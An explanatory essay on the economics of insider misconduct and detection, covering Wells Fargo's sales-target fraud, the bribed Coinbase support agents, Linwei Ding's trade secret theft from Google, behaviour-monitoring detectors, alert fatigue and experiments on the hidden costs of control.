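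Reporting can also discourage people from getting treatment. An employee who thinks he will lose his clearance if he sees a psychiatrist may stay away, leaving his illness untreated. Employers can reduce this risk by asking colleagues to report what someone does, not whether he is being treated. Under that rule, colleagues would report that Alexis had taken his bed apart and taped a microphone to the ceiling, but not a visit to a doctor about his sleep.

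By punishing 15 people, the Air Force may have made others more willing to report, since staying silent now looks dangerous too. It may also have led them to report trivial matters to protect themselves. An employer could not tell these effects apart by counting reports, because either way almost all the extra reports would concern people who had done nothing wrong. It would have to check how many reports revealed something that needed action, and how long innocent people waited to be cleared.

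## Wells Fargo and Coinbase: when misconduct pays better than honesty

Reporting misconduct achieves little when managers benefit from what causes it. Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, complained for years that their sales targets were pushing people to cheat, and thousands of employees gave customers accounts or products they had not agreed to. The bank's own rules put honest staff at a disadvantage. At Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, criminals paid support workers to copy customers' records, offering them more than their employer did. Simple economic models describe both situations and help to show what it would cost to change them.

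### Sales targets that half the regions could not meet

From 1998, Wells Fargo put growing emphasis on selling extra products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, to existing customers, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Branch sales targets generally rose every year. Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that executives had often known the targets were out of reach. People at the bank called them 50/50 plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

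Wells Fargo managers ranked districts against one another and updated every employee's scorecard daily. Each January they raised the daily targets and encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives they could sell to. In Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed a line, and the managers under them had to run along it to a whiteboard and report their sales.

Staff inflated their figures in many ways, and people at the bank called this "gaming". They opened accounts without permission, forged signatures and ordered debit cards that nobody had requested. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

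The bank tried to discourage useless accounts by tracking how many new ones received more than a trivial deposit. Some bankers then moved customers' money into the new accounts without their permission, a practice known as simulated funding. The bank also surveyed customers about the service, so some staff entered false phone numbers for customers who might complain, to keep the bank from reaching them.

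The deposit figures were informative despite the faking. The share of new accounts with a real deposit fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, as the targets became harder to meet. It had passed 95 per cent by 2016, after the targets began to grow more slowly. This suggests that the targets caused many of the bad sales, although the bank also began policing sales more closely after 2013.

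A firm hired by Wells Fargo examined more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016 and identified about 3.5 million, or 2 per cent, as potentially unauthorised (Wells Fargo, 2017). It judged accounts by how customers had used them, so the total probably includes some that people had asked for and then ignored. About 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded about $6.1 million, or $32 for each account charged.

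### Why paying for one task can damage another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs in which the employer can measure one task but not another. A simplified version fits a bank branch. Suppose a banker has 40 hours a week to divide between selling, which the bank can count, and care, such as finding out whether a customer needs the product, which it can't. If s is the hours she spends selling and c is the hours she spends on care, then:

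**s + c = 40**

The bank pays her a bonus of b dollars for each hour of selling. It pays nothing extra for care, but she finds some satisfaction in it. The first hour of care is worth about $20 to her and each further hour is worth 50 cents less, so once she is giving c hours, one more is worth 20 − c/2 dollars. She will move time from care to selling until the bonus equals the value of the last hour of care:

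**b = 20 − c/2, so c = 40 − 2b**

Every extra dollar of bonus therefore takes two hours a week away from care. The bank needs both tasks, because a sale made without care may produce an account that nobody uses, and care without any sales brings in no money. We can represent this by multiplying the two numbers of hours:

| Bonus per hour of selling | Hours selling | Hours of care | Value to the bank (s × c) |
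|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| $5 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| $10 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $15 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate bonus helps the bank and a large one hurts it, but a manager who sees only the sales figures will see them improve each time the bonus rises. The numbers are invented, and the best bonus would be different with other numbers. In the original model, workers also choose how hard to work and dislike uncertain pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary if the unmeasured task is important enough, or to give the two tasks to different people. The government might have avoided some of its trouble with USIS, the background-check company, if it had not paid bonuses partly for speed.

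This explains why bankers neglected customers. To explain why they also committed fraud, we need to add that Wells Fargo counted accounts rather than hours of honest selling. If a real sale takes two hours and a fake one takes ten minutes, a banker who gets a bonus for each account earns 12 times as much per hour by faking sales, and only conscience and the fear of being caught discourage it.

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches for most of this period, wrote in a 2004 email that a bank was "asking for trouble" if it rewarded its staff for daily sales alone. In 2012 the bank's auditors decided that measures of service and quality balanced the bonus plans adequately. They based this mainly on the plan documents and did not interview any bankers.

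### Why bankers feared honesty more than cheating

The bonuses were fairly small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The directors' law firm read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in someone's dismissal or resignation. In those records, employees often blamed pressure to meet targets and seldom mentioned bonuses. They may have blamed pressure because it is a more sympathetic excuse than greed, and the firm did not choose the records at random. But the bank's own investigators had also written in 2004 that staff cheated because they feared losing their jobs.

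This fear mattered so much because it could make cheating the safer choice even without a bonus. Let m be the chance that a banker who stays honest and misses her target loses her job, and q the chance that a banker who cheats loses hers. If losing the job means a loss of L in either case, her expected loss is mL if she stays honest and qL if she cheats, so cheating is safer whenever m is greater than q. Higher pay would not help, because it raises L in both cases. In practice, a dismissal for fraud does more damage to a career than one for missing a target, so q would have to be somewhat lower than m before cheating became safer.

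We don't know m. Witnesses told the law firm that managers sometimes dismissed people for missing targets, but the firm could not establish how many. Staff responded to the risk they believed they faced, and many believed it was high.

The chance of being caught seems to have been very low. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought charges against five former executives. It alleged that 30,000 employees a month showed a warning sign of simulated funding, and that the bank referred an average of three of them for investigation, according to American Banker. Some of these employees may have been innocent, since customers also move money between their own accounts. But even if only one in ten was guilty, the bank referred at most one guilty employee in 1,000 each month. An earlier search, in 2013, excluded anyone with fewer than 50 suspicious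 transfers.

The bank then paused this kind of monitoring until July 2014. According to the directors' report, the bank was trying to find the root cause of the cheating, but the OCC alleged that it wanted to limit the number of dismissals. An email from Patricia Callahan, the bank's chief administrative officer, supports the OCC's allegation. She wrote that managers were trying to "limit the damage" from further dismissals while the press was interested.

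Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct in a little over five years, or roughly 1 per cent of its branch staff a year. John Stumpf, the chief executive, saw the 1 per cent figure in 2013 and took it as good news, because it seemed to show that nearly everyone was honest. But it included only the people the bank had caught. It was also an annual figure, and in some years more than a third of the staff left and were replaced, so the share dismissed at some point was higher.

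Nobody knows how many people cheated. The OCC alleged that hundreds of thousands had over 14 years, but it reached that number by assuming the bank was as bad at finding other kinds of cheating as at finding simulated funding. In its 2020 settlement with the government, the bank admitted that thousands had cheated.

### What happened to staff who complained

Employees accurately described the problem to senior managers. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* quotes a 2010 complaint to Tolstedt and the bank's general counsel that the targets were now high enough to "force the staff to cheat". In 2012 another employee told them that they had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level. This employee did not want the local branch investigated, because the cause lay with upper management. Complaints to the bank's ethics hotline rose every year from 2006 to 2014. Stumpf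 later agreed under oath that employees had done all they could to complain.

In a 2004 report, the bank's investigators also recommended reducing or abolishing the targets and no longer threatening to dismiss people who missed them. Cases of gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and two similar banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentive schemes. The report went to the chief auditor and several others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up.

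Some employees who reported misconduct may have lost their jobs for it. A Wells Fargo branch manager in Pomona, California, reported that bankers under her were opening accounts without customers' knowledge, and the bank dismissed her in September 2011. OSHA (2017), a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, found that her reports had contributed to the dismissal. It ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay $577,500, though the bank could still appeal.

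The directors' law firm found no pattern of retaliation, but its review was limited and still unfinished when the directors published their report. By then the firm had closely examined ten case files and approached 11 former employees, three of whom agreed to talk. One case does not establish a pattern, but a review this small could easily have missed a pattern if there was one.

Persuading more people to report, which might seem the main lesson of Fort Hood and the Teixeira leaks, would not have been enough at Wells Fargo. The bank already had plenty of reports, but acting on them would have meant selling less. According to the OCC, pressure to meet sales targets produced many genuine sales as well as false ones, and the false ones inflated a figure that the bank advertised to investors. The executives who read the complaints therefore had a financial reason to blame individual bankers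 and keep the targets.

### The penalties, and how late they came

Wells Fargo agreed to pay $190 million in penalties in September 2016, abolished its sales targets that autumn and lost its chief executive. In February 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and prosecutors promised not to charge it if it kept to the agreement for three years. The Federal Reserve had also capped the bank's assets in a 2018 order. It lifted the cap in 2025 and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

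The executives fared differently. Stumpf paid $17.5 million and Tolstedt was fined $17 million, according to Banking Dive, and neither may work in banking again. The board also cancelled about $66 million of Tolstedt's shares and options. She was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, according to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*.

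Three others fought the OCC's charges. In January 2025, after a 38-day hearing, the OCC (2025) ruled against all three. It ordered Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch network's risk officer, to pay $10 million and two former auditors to pay $8.5 million between them. They all appealed. That April the OCC settled with the auditors for $100,000 and $50,000. Later in the year it settled with Russ Anderson without requiring her to pay anything, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

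Russ Anderson says that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks, and correctly notes that 5,300 dismissals are less than one per branch per year. But like Stumpf, she counts only the people the bank caught. The OCC collected more than $43 million from former executives, most of it years after the misconduct. Nobody setting sales targets in 2005 could have predicted who would pay.

### How criminals bought Coinbase's customer data

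Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its customer support agents outside the United States. The agents copied names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). The criminals planned to use this information to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company.

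In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase refused to pay and offered a $20 million reward fund for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It said the agents had not exposed any passwords, private keys or funds, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked into sending money. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that the theft affected tens of thousands of customers. Coinbase expected the theft to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune (2025).

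Two weeks after the announcement, customers had filed eight class actions against Coinbase and shareholders had filed one, according to White's *Thoughts tagged "Coinbase"*. Customers had also sued TaskUs, a contractor they alleged was responsible for the breach.

Coinbase told affected customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its own monitoring had detected the improper access. By then, the data was already gone. Support agents open customers' records all day, so a single lookup for a criminal may look the same as one for a customer who has forgotten a password.

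### The lowest bribe a worker would accept

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how a government could keep its law enforcers honest when offenders were willing to bribe them. Their approach also works for a support agent. Suppose a criminal offers her a bribe of b dollars, she has a chance q of being caught, and being caught would cost her L. If she refuses, nothing changes. If she accepts, she gains b and loses qL on average, so someone who cares only about money, and doesn't mind risk, accepts when:

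**b > qL**

If she has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose $6,000, any bribe above $1,200 exceeds her expected loss. If she also had to give up the bribe when caught, she would keep it only 80 per cent of the time, so the criminal would have to offer more than $1,500 ($1,200 divided by 0.8).

The loss consists of the extra pay that her job gives her over the next best one, for as long as she expected to stay, plus any punishment. Suppose the job pays $100 a month more than she could earn elsewhere, she expects to stay for 40 months, and the punishment is equivalent to a $2,000 fine. Her loss is then 100 × 40 + 2,000, or $6,000. An employer with 1,000 such agents could raise the lowest bribe in several ways:

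| Change | Lowest bribe | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | None |
| Pay every agent $50 a month more | $1,600 | $600,000 a year |
| Double the chance of being caught, to 40% | $2,400 | Software, investigators and more inquiries into honest staff |
| Add $6,000 to the punishment | $2,400 | Little, except to anyone wrongly found guilty |

Higher pay is expensive because everyone receives it, including agents who would never have taken a bribe. Each agent gets $2,000 more over 40 months, but the lowest bribe worth taking rises by only $400, because an agent who accepts has only a one in five chance of losing the extra pay. To raise that bribe to $10,000 through pay alone, the employer would have to give every agent another $1,100 a month, which would cost $13.2 million a year in total. The employer would recover part of this, since better-paid staff stay longer and good applicants are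 easier to find.

Becker and Stigler suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which workers put down a deposit when they start, or earn a pension, and forfeit it if they are dismissed for misconduct. Honest workers eventually get the money, so the employer does not have to pay them much extra. But few support agents could afford a large deposit, and a dishonest employer could invent a charge to keep it.

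Better detection means watching honest staff more closely, which can reduce their goodwill towards their employer. If new software flags 5 per cent of the 1,000 agents each year, investigators must question about 50 people, nearly all of them innocent. Detection is also a weak deterrent for an agent with little to lose. An agent who plans to leave next week, and lives where nobody will prosecute her, may accept a small bribe even if she is certain to be caught.

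Heavier punishment can be hard to impose, although it looks inexpensive because it falls mainly on the guilty. An agent with no savings cannot pay a large fine, and an American company may struggle to get a contractor's employee prosecuted abroad. Heavier punishment also makes mistakes more serious. If the employer wrongly punishes one honest agent in 1,000 each year, adding $6,000 to the fine costs honest agents an average of only $6 each a year, but one innocent person pays the full $6,000. An agent who has already taken one bribe also has less reason to refuse the next, especially if the criminals threaten to expose her.

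The criminals also need to bribe only a few agents, while the employer has to make every agent expensive to bribe. Bribing ten agents at $1,200 each would cost $12,000. A one in 1,000 chance of collecting a $20 million ransom is worth $20,000 on average, not counting anything stolen from customers. Even at $10,000 an agent, the ten bribes would total only 0.5% of the ransom, so no realistic wage would probably have protected Coinbase.

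An employer may do better to reduce what each support agent can sell. It could let agents open a record only when that customer has asked for help, hide images of identity documents, and limit how many records anyone can open in a day. These limits would slow service, and some customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a supervisor.

Coinbase's response may also discourage later attempts. Stolen data is worth less to criminals if they expect the victim to refuse a ransom, though they can still use the data to defraud customers. The reward fund makes the criminals more likely to be caught, because accomplices who know each other's names now have a reason to inform.

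### What the bribe condition leaves out

Most people have a conscience, which we can add to the condition as an extra term k, so that a worker accepts a bribe only when b > qL + k. For many people, no realistic bribe would be large enough.

This protects the employer more than you would expect from the numbers above, because criminals do not know who is willing, so every approach is risky. Suppose they approach agents one at a time, 1 per cent of agents would accept, and one in ten of those who refuse would report the offer. The criminals then have a 9 per cent chance of finding a willing agent before somebody reports them. If 10 per cent of agents would accept, their chance rises to 53 per cent. An employer may therefore gain more from making reporting easy than from raising everyone's pay slightly.

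A grievance can make k negative, meaning that a worker would pay to do the damage. Nobody bribed Muneeb Akhter to delete the government databases at Opexus. He had also just lost his job, so only the threat of punishment could still deter him. An employer can sometimes prevent a grievance by treating people fairly, which may cost less than outbidding a criminal.

Staff who act from ideology are harder to influence through pay. Nidal Hasan did not carry out the Fort Hood shooting for money, and losing a salary or pension will not deter someone who believes a cause is worth dying for. A higher wage may even help the employer's enemies if it persuades such a person to stay.

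### Coercion and the Northern Bank robbery

Pay is irrelevant when criminals threaten someone's family, as they did in the Northern Bank robbery of 2004. The thieves did not have to find dishonest managers or offer anything to the two they chose. In the model, a manager in that position compares qL with the harm he expects if he refuses. The death of his wife or child would be worse than any loss of salary or pension, or any prison sentence.

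Coercion also makes it harder to punish people who were bribed. A coerced manager may act exactly like a bribed one, because the thieves will have ordered the coerced manager to behave normally. If a bank forgives everyone who claims to have been threatened, it gives corrupt staff an excuse, but if it punishes them, it will sometimes punish people whose families were held at gunpoint.

The two-person rule did make the crime harder, since the thieves had to seize two families instead of one. A bank could go further by requiring approval from a third person in another city, whose name the branch staff do not know. It could also fit a time lock that nobody at the branch can override. Thieves who know about the lock have less reason to kidnap anyone during the night, but they could still hold the families until it opens in the morning. The lock would also make honest managers wait whenever a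 customer needed more cash than the tills held.

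## Trade secret theft at Google: finding a thief among people doing ordinary work

Coinbase's support agents could copy customers' records without standing out because opening records was their job. Google had the same difficulty with Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on its AI supercomputers and copied confidential documents about them for almost a year. Google's logs recorded the copying, but nobody at the company noticed it until an outsider reported him.

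### A year of copying that looked like note-taking

Ding joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that runs the chips in its supercomputing data centres, so he was allowed to read confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that make thousands of chips work together. According to the Justice Department's 2025 indictment, he uploaded this material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

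According to the indictment, Google authenticated every device on its network, logged file transfers, and kept badge and login records in a database that automated tools and analysts checked for signs of malicious activity. Prosecutors had reason to describe these controls favourably, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

Ding's habits helped to hide what he was doing. The Wire China reports that from his first day he took copious notes on his work laptop, about his job and about a self-help book. An engineer who copies passages from internal documents into his notes is usually just trying to learn. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's way of copying also removed the contextual information that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents.

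The volume of data also helped hide Ding's copying. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. If the number was similar while he was copying, his 1,255 documents made up about one in every 1.7 million transfers.

The best evidence of his motives was outside Google. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could replicate Google's computing platform. Google could see his uploads but not the investors' questions. Prosecutors argued that he uploaded more documents when the investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

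### The investigator who closed the case

Google first caught Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about other employees, so the company suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and Fuller noticed that his room was very dark.

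Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and had no other job. He signed an affidavit stating he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. Two weeks earlier, Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors on stage in Beijing.

An affidavit of this kind is weak evidence, because an honest employee and a thief will both sign it. Fuller could have learned much more from the logs of Ding's earlier transfers. Google had just confirmed that Ding had sent internal files to a personal account, which made him far more likely than the average engineer to be a thief, so searching his history would have been worth a day's work. Google ran that search three weeks later and found the uploads.

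Google also missed a sign that Ding was abroad. He had asked an intern to scan his badge at the office, and she did so on three days that December. According to the indictment, Google had an alert for when an employee's badge and computer appeared to be in different places, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag this mismatch. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office. Investigators who followed up every mismatch might therefore have found mostly people working from home.

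Ding resigned on 26 December, having booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. A few days later someone told Google about his presentation, and within an hour the company had suspended his network access. But it did not lock his laptop until the next morning, and he deleted thousands of the copied files in the half hour before that. Opexus made a similar mistake when it left Muneeb Akhter's account open after firing him. Google was luckier because its logs still showed what Ding had taken. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

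### How many files he took

Press reports of the theft give totals from 500 files to 14,000. Most of them are correct but count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the original charges, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the revised charges, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents | Everything prosecutors said he transferred in 2022 and 2023 |
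| About 14,000 pages | The estimated length of those 1,255 documents |
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

The lowest figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), and some newspapers were still using it in September 2026. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives both the 1,255 documents and the 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), a report from the first day of the trial, gives 14,000 files, almost certainly a mistake for pages.

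Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not kept the 105 documents secret. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), and some carried no confidentiality notice. The lawyers also pointed to a cartoon that Google had marked as confidential. But the indictment describes the trade secrets as restricted to staff whose work required them. The jury convicted Ding, so it must have thought Google had protected at least some of the material reasonably well. Poor labels also weaken monitoring, because software that looks for the word "confidential" will miss an unmarked chip design and flag harmless files like the cartoon.

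In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence merely suggested Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

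On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. Ding is appealing against his conviction. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

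### How behaviour monitoring works

Labels can be missing or wrong, so many companies also use software that looks for unusual behaviour. From logs of who opened, copied or sent which files and when, the software works out a baseline, meaning what is normal for each user or for a peer group, such as the engineers on a team. It then scores each user's activity by how far it departs from the baseline. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation.

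A simple version of the score is:

**score = (today's count − usual count) / usual variation**

The usual variation is the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily count typically falls from its average. Suppose an engineer sends an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If she sends 45 one day, her score is (45 − 20) / 5 = 5. If her daily counts follow a bell curve, a score that high will almost never occur by chance. But changing teams or backing up a finished project can also produce it, and the software can't distinguish either from theft.

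If the software compares people only with their own past, someone who has always copied a great deal looks normal, but if it compares them with their colleagues, it will keep flagging the most diligent reader on the team. Ding was a heavy note-taker among engineers who needed many of the same documents, so a monitor that counted what he read or copied would probably have flagged little.

His uploads were more conspicuous. He sent 129 files to his personal account on the first day and nearly 600 over three months. A detector that counted transfers to personal accounts would have had a good chance of flagging the first day's uploads. But an analyst would still have had to doubt his explanation, and Fuller accepted it in 2023.

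### Why detectors do better in research than in offices

Researchers have built many such detectors, and the best are nearly perfect on CERT, a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers usually report an F1 score out of 1, which is high only if a detector catches most of the threats and most of what it flags is a real threat. When the Chimera project tested existing detectors, they averaged 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on Chimera's own data from simulated staff. A detector that does well on CERT may therefore have learned the patterns of that one simulation, and a real office will differ from both simulations.

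CERT also contains far more insiders than a real company would expect. One widely used version has 70 insiders among its 1,000 employees. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest staff. By the formula used for the polygraph, about 99 per cent of the people it flags in that dataset will be insiders. If only one employee in 10,000 is an insider, about 9 per cent of the people it flags will be.

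The simulated insiders behave as the dataset's designers imagined insiders would. Real logs are an imperfect test too, because a company testing a detector on its own logs will count an undiscovered thief as an honest employee and record a correct alert about him as a false alarm.

### What it costs to read the alerts

Suppose a company with 50,000 staff uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them each day. The detector will produce 50 false alerts a day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. If an analyst needs two hours to check each one, checking them all takes 25,000 hours. A full-time analyst works about 1,800 hours a year, so the company needs about 14 analysts to check the false alerts.

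The number of analysts depends heavily on the threshold. This table uses the engineer who usually sends 20 files a day, and assumes that everyone's daily counts follow a bell curve:

| Files in a day that trigger an alert | Honest staff flagged each day | Alerts a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1% | 500 | 139 |
| 36 | 0.1% | 50 | 14 |
| 39 | 0.01% | 5 | 1 or 2 |

In the table, raising the threshold from 32 files to 39 cuts the work by 99 per cent and lets a thief take only seven more files a day. The real saving in work would be smaller, because honest people have very busy days more often than a bell curve predicts. A higher threshold also does nothing to catch a thief who takes a few files at a time.

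Google must also decide whether to assess each transfer or each person. If its software flagged 0.1 per cent of the company's six million daily transfers, it would produce 6,000 alerts a day, enough to occupy 1,500 analysts. Monitoring on that scale is possible only if the software combines each person's activity into a single score, which can hide one suspicious transfer among many ordinary ones.

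A company can use its analysts better by investigating fewer people more thoroughly. Suppose the 14 analysts find that one alert in 50 involves a real breach of the rules, however minor, and spend another eight hours on each of those employees, about 250 a year, searching their past transfers and checking where they have been working. That would take 2,000 hours a year, about the work of one more analyst. The extra searches would probably have exposed Ding on 8 December 2023. But most of the employees whose records were searched would only have been careless, for example by sending a presentation to a personal email address to finish it at home.

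### What constant false alarms did to the guards at Y-12

These calculations assume that an analyst checks the last alert of the year as carefully as the first. Suppose ten thieves a year each trigger one alert at the company with 50,000 staff. Each of its 14 analysts would read about 900 alerts a year and see one caused by a real thief about every 17 months, so an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

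The guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex had much the same problem before the protesters broke in. Bunn and Sagan describe a tenfold rise in false alarms there. If the number of intruders had stayed the same, each alarm was only about a tenth as likely to be real. Each alarm also took more effort to check, because the cameras were broken and somebody had to go and look.

The protesters reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium, the material used in nuclear weapons. They painted slogans on it and hammered on the wall. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that a guard had heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The guards were so used to harmless explanations that they assumed one during an actual break-in.

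Telling guards to be more vigilant would not have changed what they learned from each shift. Repairing the cameras would have helped, because a guard can glance at a screen hundreds of times a day. Managers can also stage threats. Airports show screeners pictures of bags with fake weapons in them, so that they find a weapon often enough to keep looking. If a company added one staged theft to every 100 alerts, its analysts would have 1 per cent more work, and it would learn how many thefts they miss.

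### When the alarm works but the theft goes on

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers in another case at Google, in which the alarm apparently worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* names them as Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked at another technology company. No court has decided whether the charges are true.

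The indictment alleges that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google's files to an outside communications platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Like Ding, she signed an affidavit; hers stated that she had not shared confidential information with outsiders. Prosecutors allege that her statement was false, and that she and her husband continued to open Google's files on their own devices.

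They also allege that the couple spent months copying more material from Google and from Khosravi's employer without transferring any files. The night before they travelled to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly copied trade secrets from Khosravi's work computer. If this is true, Google's alert ended her access to Google's network but could not recover what she already had or protect Khosravi's employer, which may not have known about the alert. Companies could warn one another about such cases, but they would be sharing suspicions about people who had not been convicted, and sometimes about their relatives.

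Intel alleges a shorter gap between an alarm and a theft in its lawsuit against a former software engineer. It says that its controls blocked him from copying a file shortly before he left, and that he tried again days later and succeeded. If so, the block didn't prevent the theft, but it could have served as a warning. An employee who is about to leave and has just tried to make a forbidden copy is much more likely than average to be a thief. Intel could have limited his access that day to what he needed to hand over his work. But departing staff also try to save family photographs and old payslips, and a company that locks out everyone who does this will lose their last days of work.

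### What tighter access costs

Companies can rely less on alarms if fewer people can open sensitive documents. Google is moving in this direction. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that "those open environments will become more constrained", according to Mint. The company already restricts where some badges work and makes engineers do their most sensitive tasks in rooms where outside computers and phones are not allowed. In the summer of 2025 it also told staff that it was restricting outside applications and AI systems.

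The logs supplied much of the proof against Ding, but Google searched them properly only after the tip. So in his case, Google was only partly right when it told the same reporters that its controls had allowed it to catch thieves and bring them to justice.

Each restriction takes time from people who were never going to steal anything. Suppose each of the 50,000 staff has to request access to a document once a month, and each request takes the requester and approver 15 minutes in total. That is 150,000 hours a year, or about 83 full-time jobs, six times as many as the company needs to read its alerts. Managers may not notice this lost time, because it is spread over everyone's working day and appears in no security budget. The estimate excludes the time engineers spend waiting for an answer.

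Engineers also learn from designs they have no immediate need to read. An engineer who can look at another team's work may find a mistake in it, or discover that the team has already solved a problem she was about to spend a month on. Requests for access can't fully replace open access, because she has to know a document exists before she can ask for it.

Tighter limits on access would probably have protected Google against most of the 160,000 people who could open many of the documents in Ding's case. They would have done less to stop Ding, because he needed much of this material for his job.

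## The hidden costs of control: how people respond to being restricted and watched

Google's tighter limits on access will take up its engineers' time, and they may also reduce goodwill towards the company. An employee who has to ask permission to read a document, or who learns that software records what she opens, may conclude that her employer does not trust her. She may then work less carefully or care less about the company's interests. Economists call this a hidden cost of control. If the effect is large, a security measure could help create the disgruntled employees it is supposed to stop. Experimenters have found the effect repeatedly but disagree about its size.

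### A game about trust and minimum effort

The best-known test is a laboratory game that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006. One player is the employer and the other is the worker. The worker starts with 120 points, which are worth real money, and the employer starts with none. The worker then decides how many points, x, to give up, and the employer receives two points for each of them:

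**worker's payoff = 120 − x**

**employer's payoff = 2x**

The points a worker gives up represent effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. If the worker gives 40 points, both players finish with 80. A worker who cares only about money gives nothing.

Before the worker chose how much to give, the employer decided whether to impose a minimum, which was fixed at 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each worker said what they would give with and without the minimum, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices.

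If all workers were selfish, every employer should impose the minimum, because it is free and guarantees at least a few points. The results were very different:

| Minimum available to the employer | Average gift if the employer did not impose it | Average gift if the employer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum. The lowest minimum did the most damage, cutting the employer's average payoff from about 50 points to 24. A minimum of 20 did almost no harm on average, because it forced selfish workers to give a substantial amount. More than two-thirds of employers chose not to impose a minimum when the one available was 5 or 10, so many seem to have expected the reaction.

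When Falk and Kosfeld asked workers how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had reduced their gifts said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Workers gave more when the minimum was a fixed rule of the game than when the employer had chosen to impose it.

### What happened when others repeated the game

Other economists have had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study*, repeated the version with the 10-point minimum and failed to replicate the original result. By 2010 their team had run three repetitions with 364 subjects. An early paper on these, *Hidden Costs of Control: Three Repetitions and an Extension*, concluded that the results "largely conflict" with the original, because the hidden costs were mostly small.

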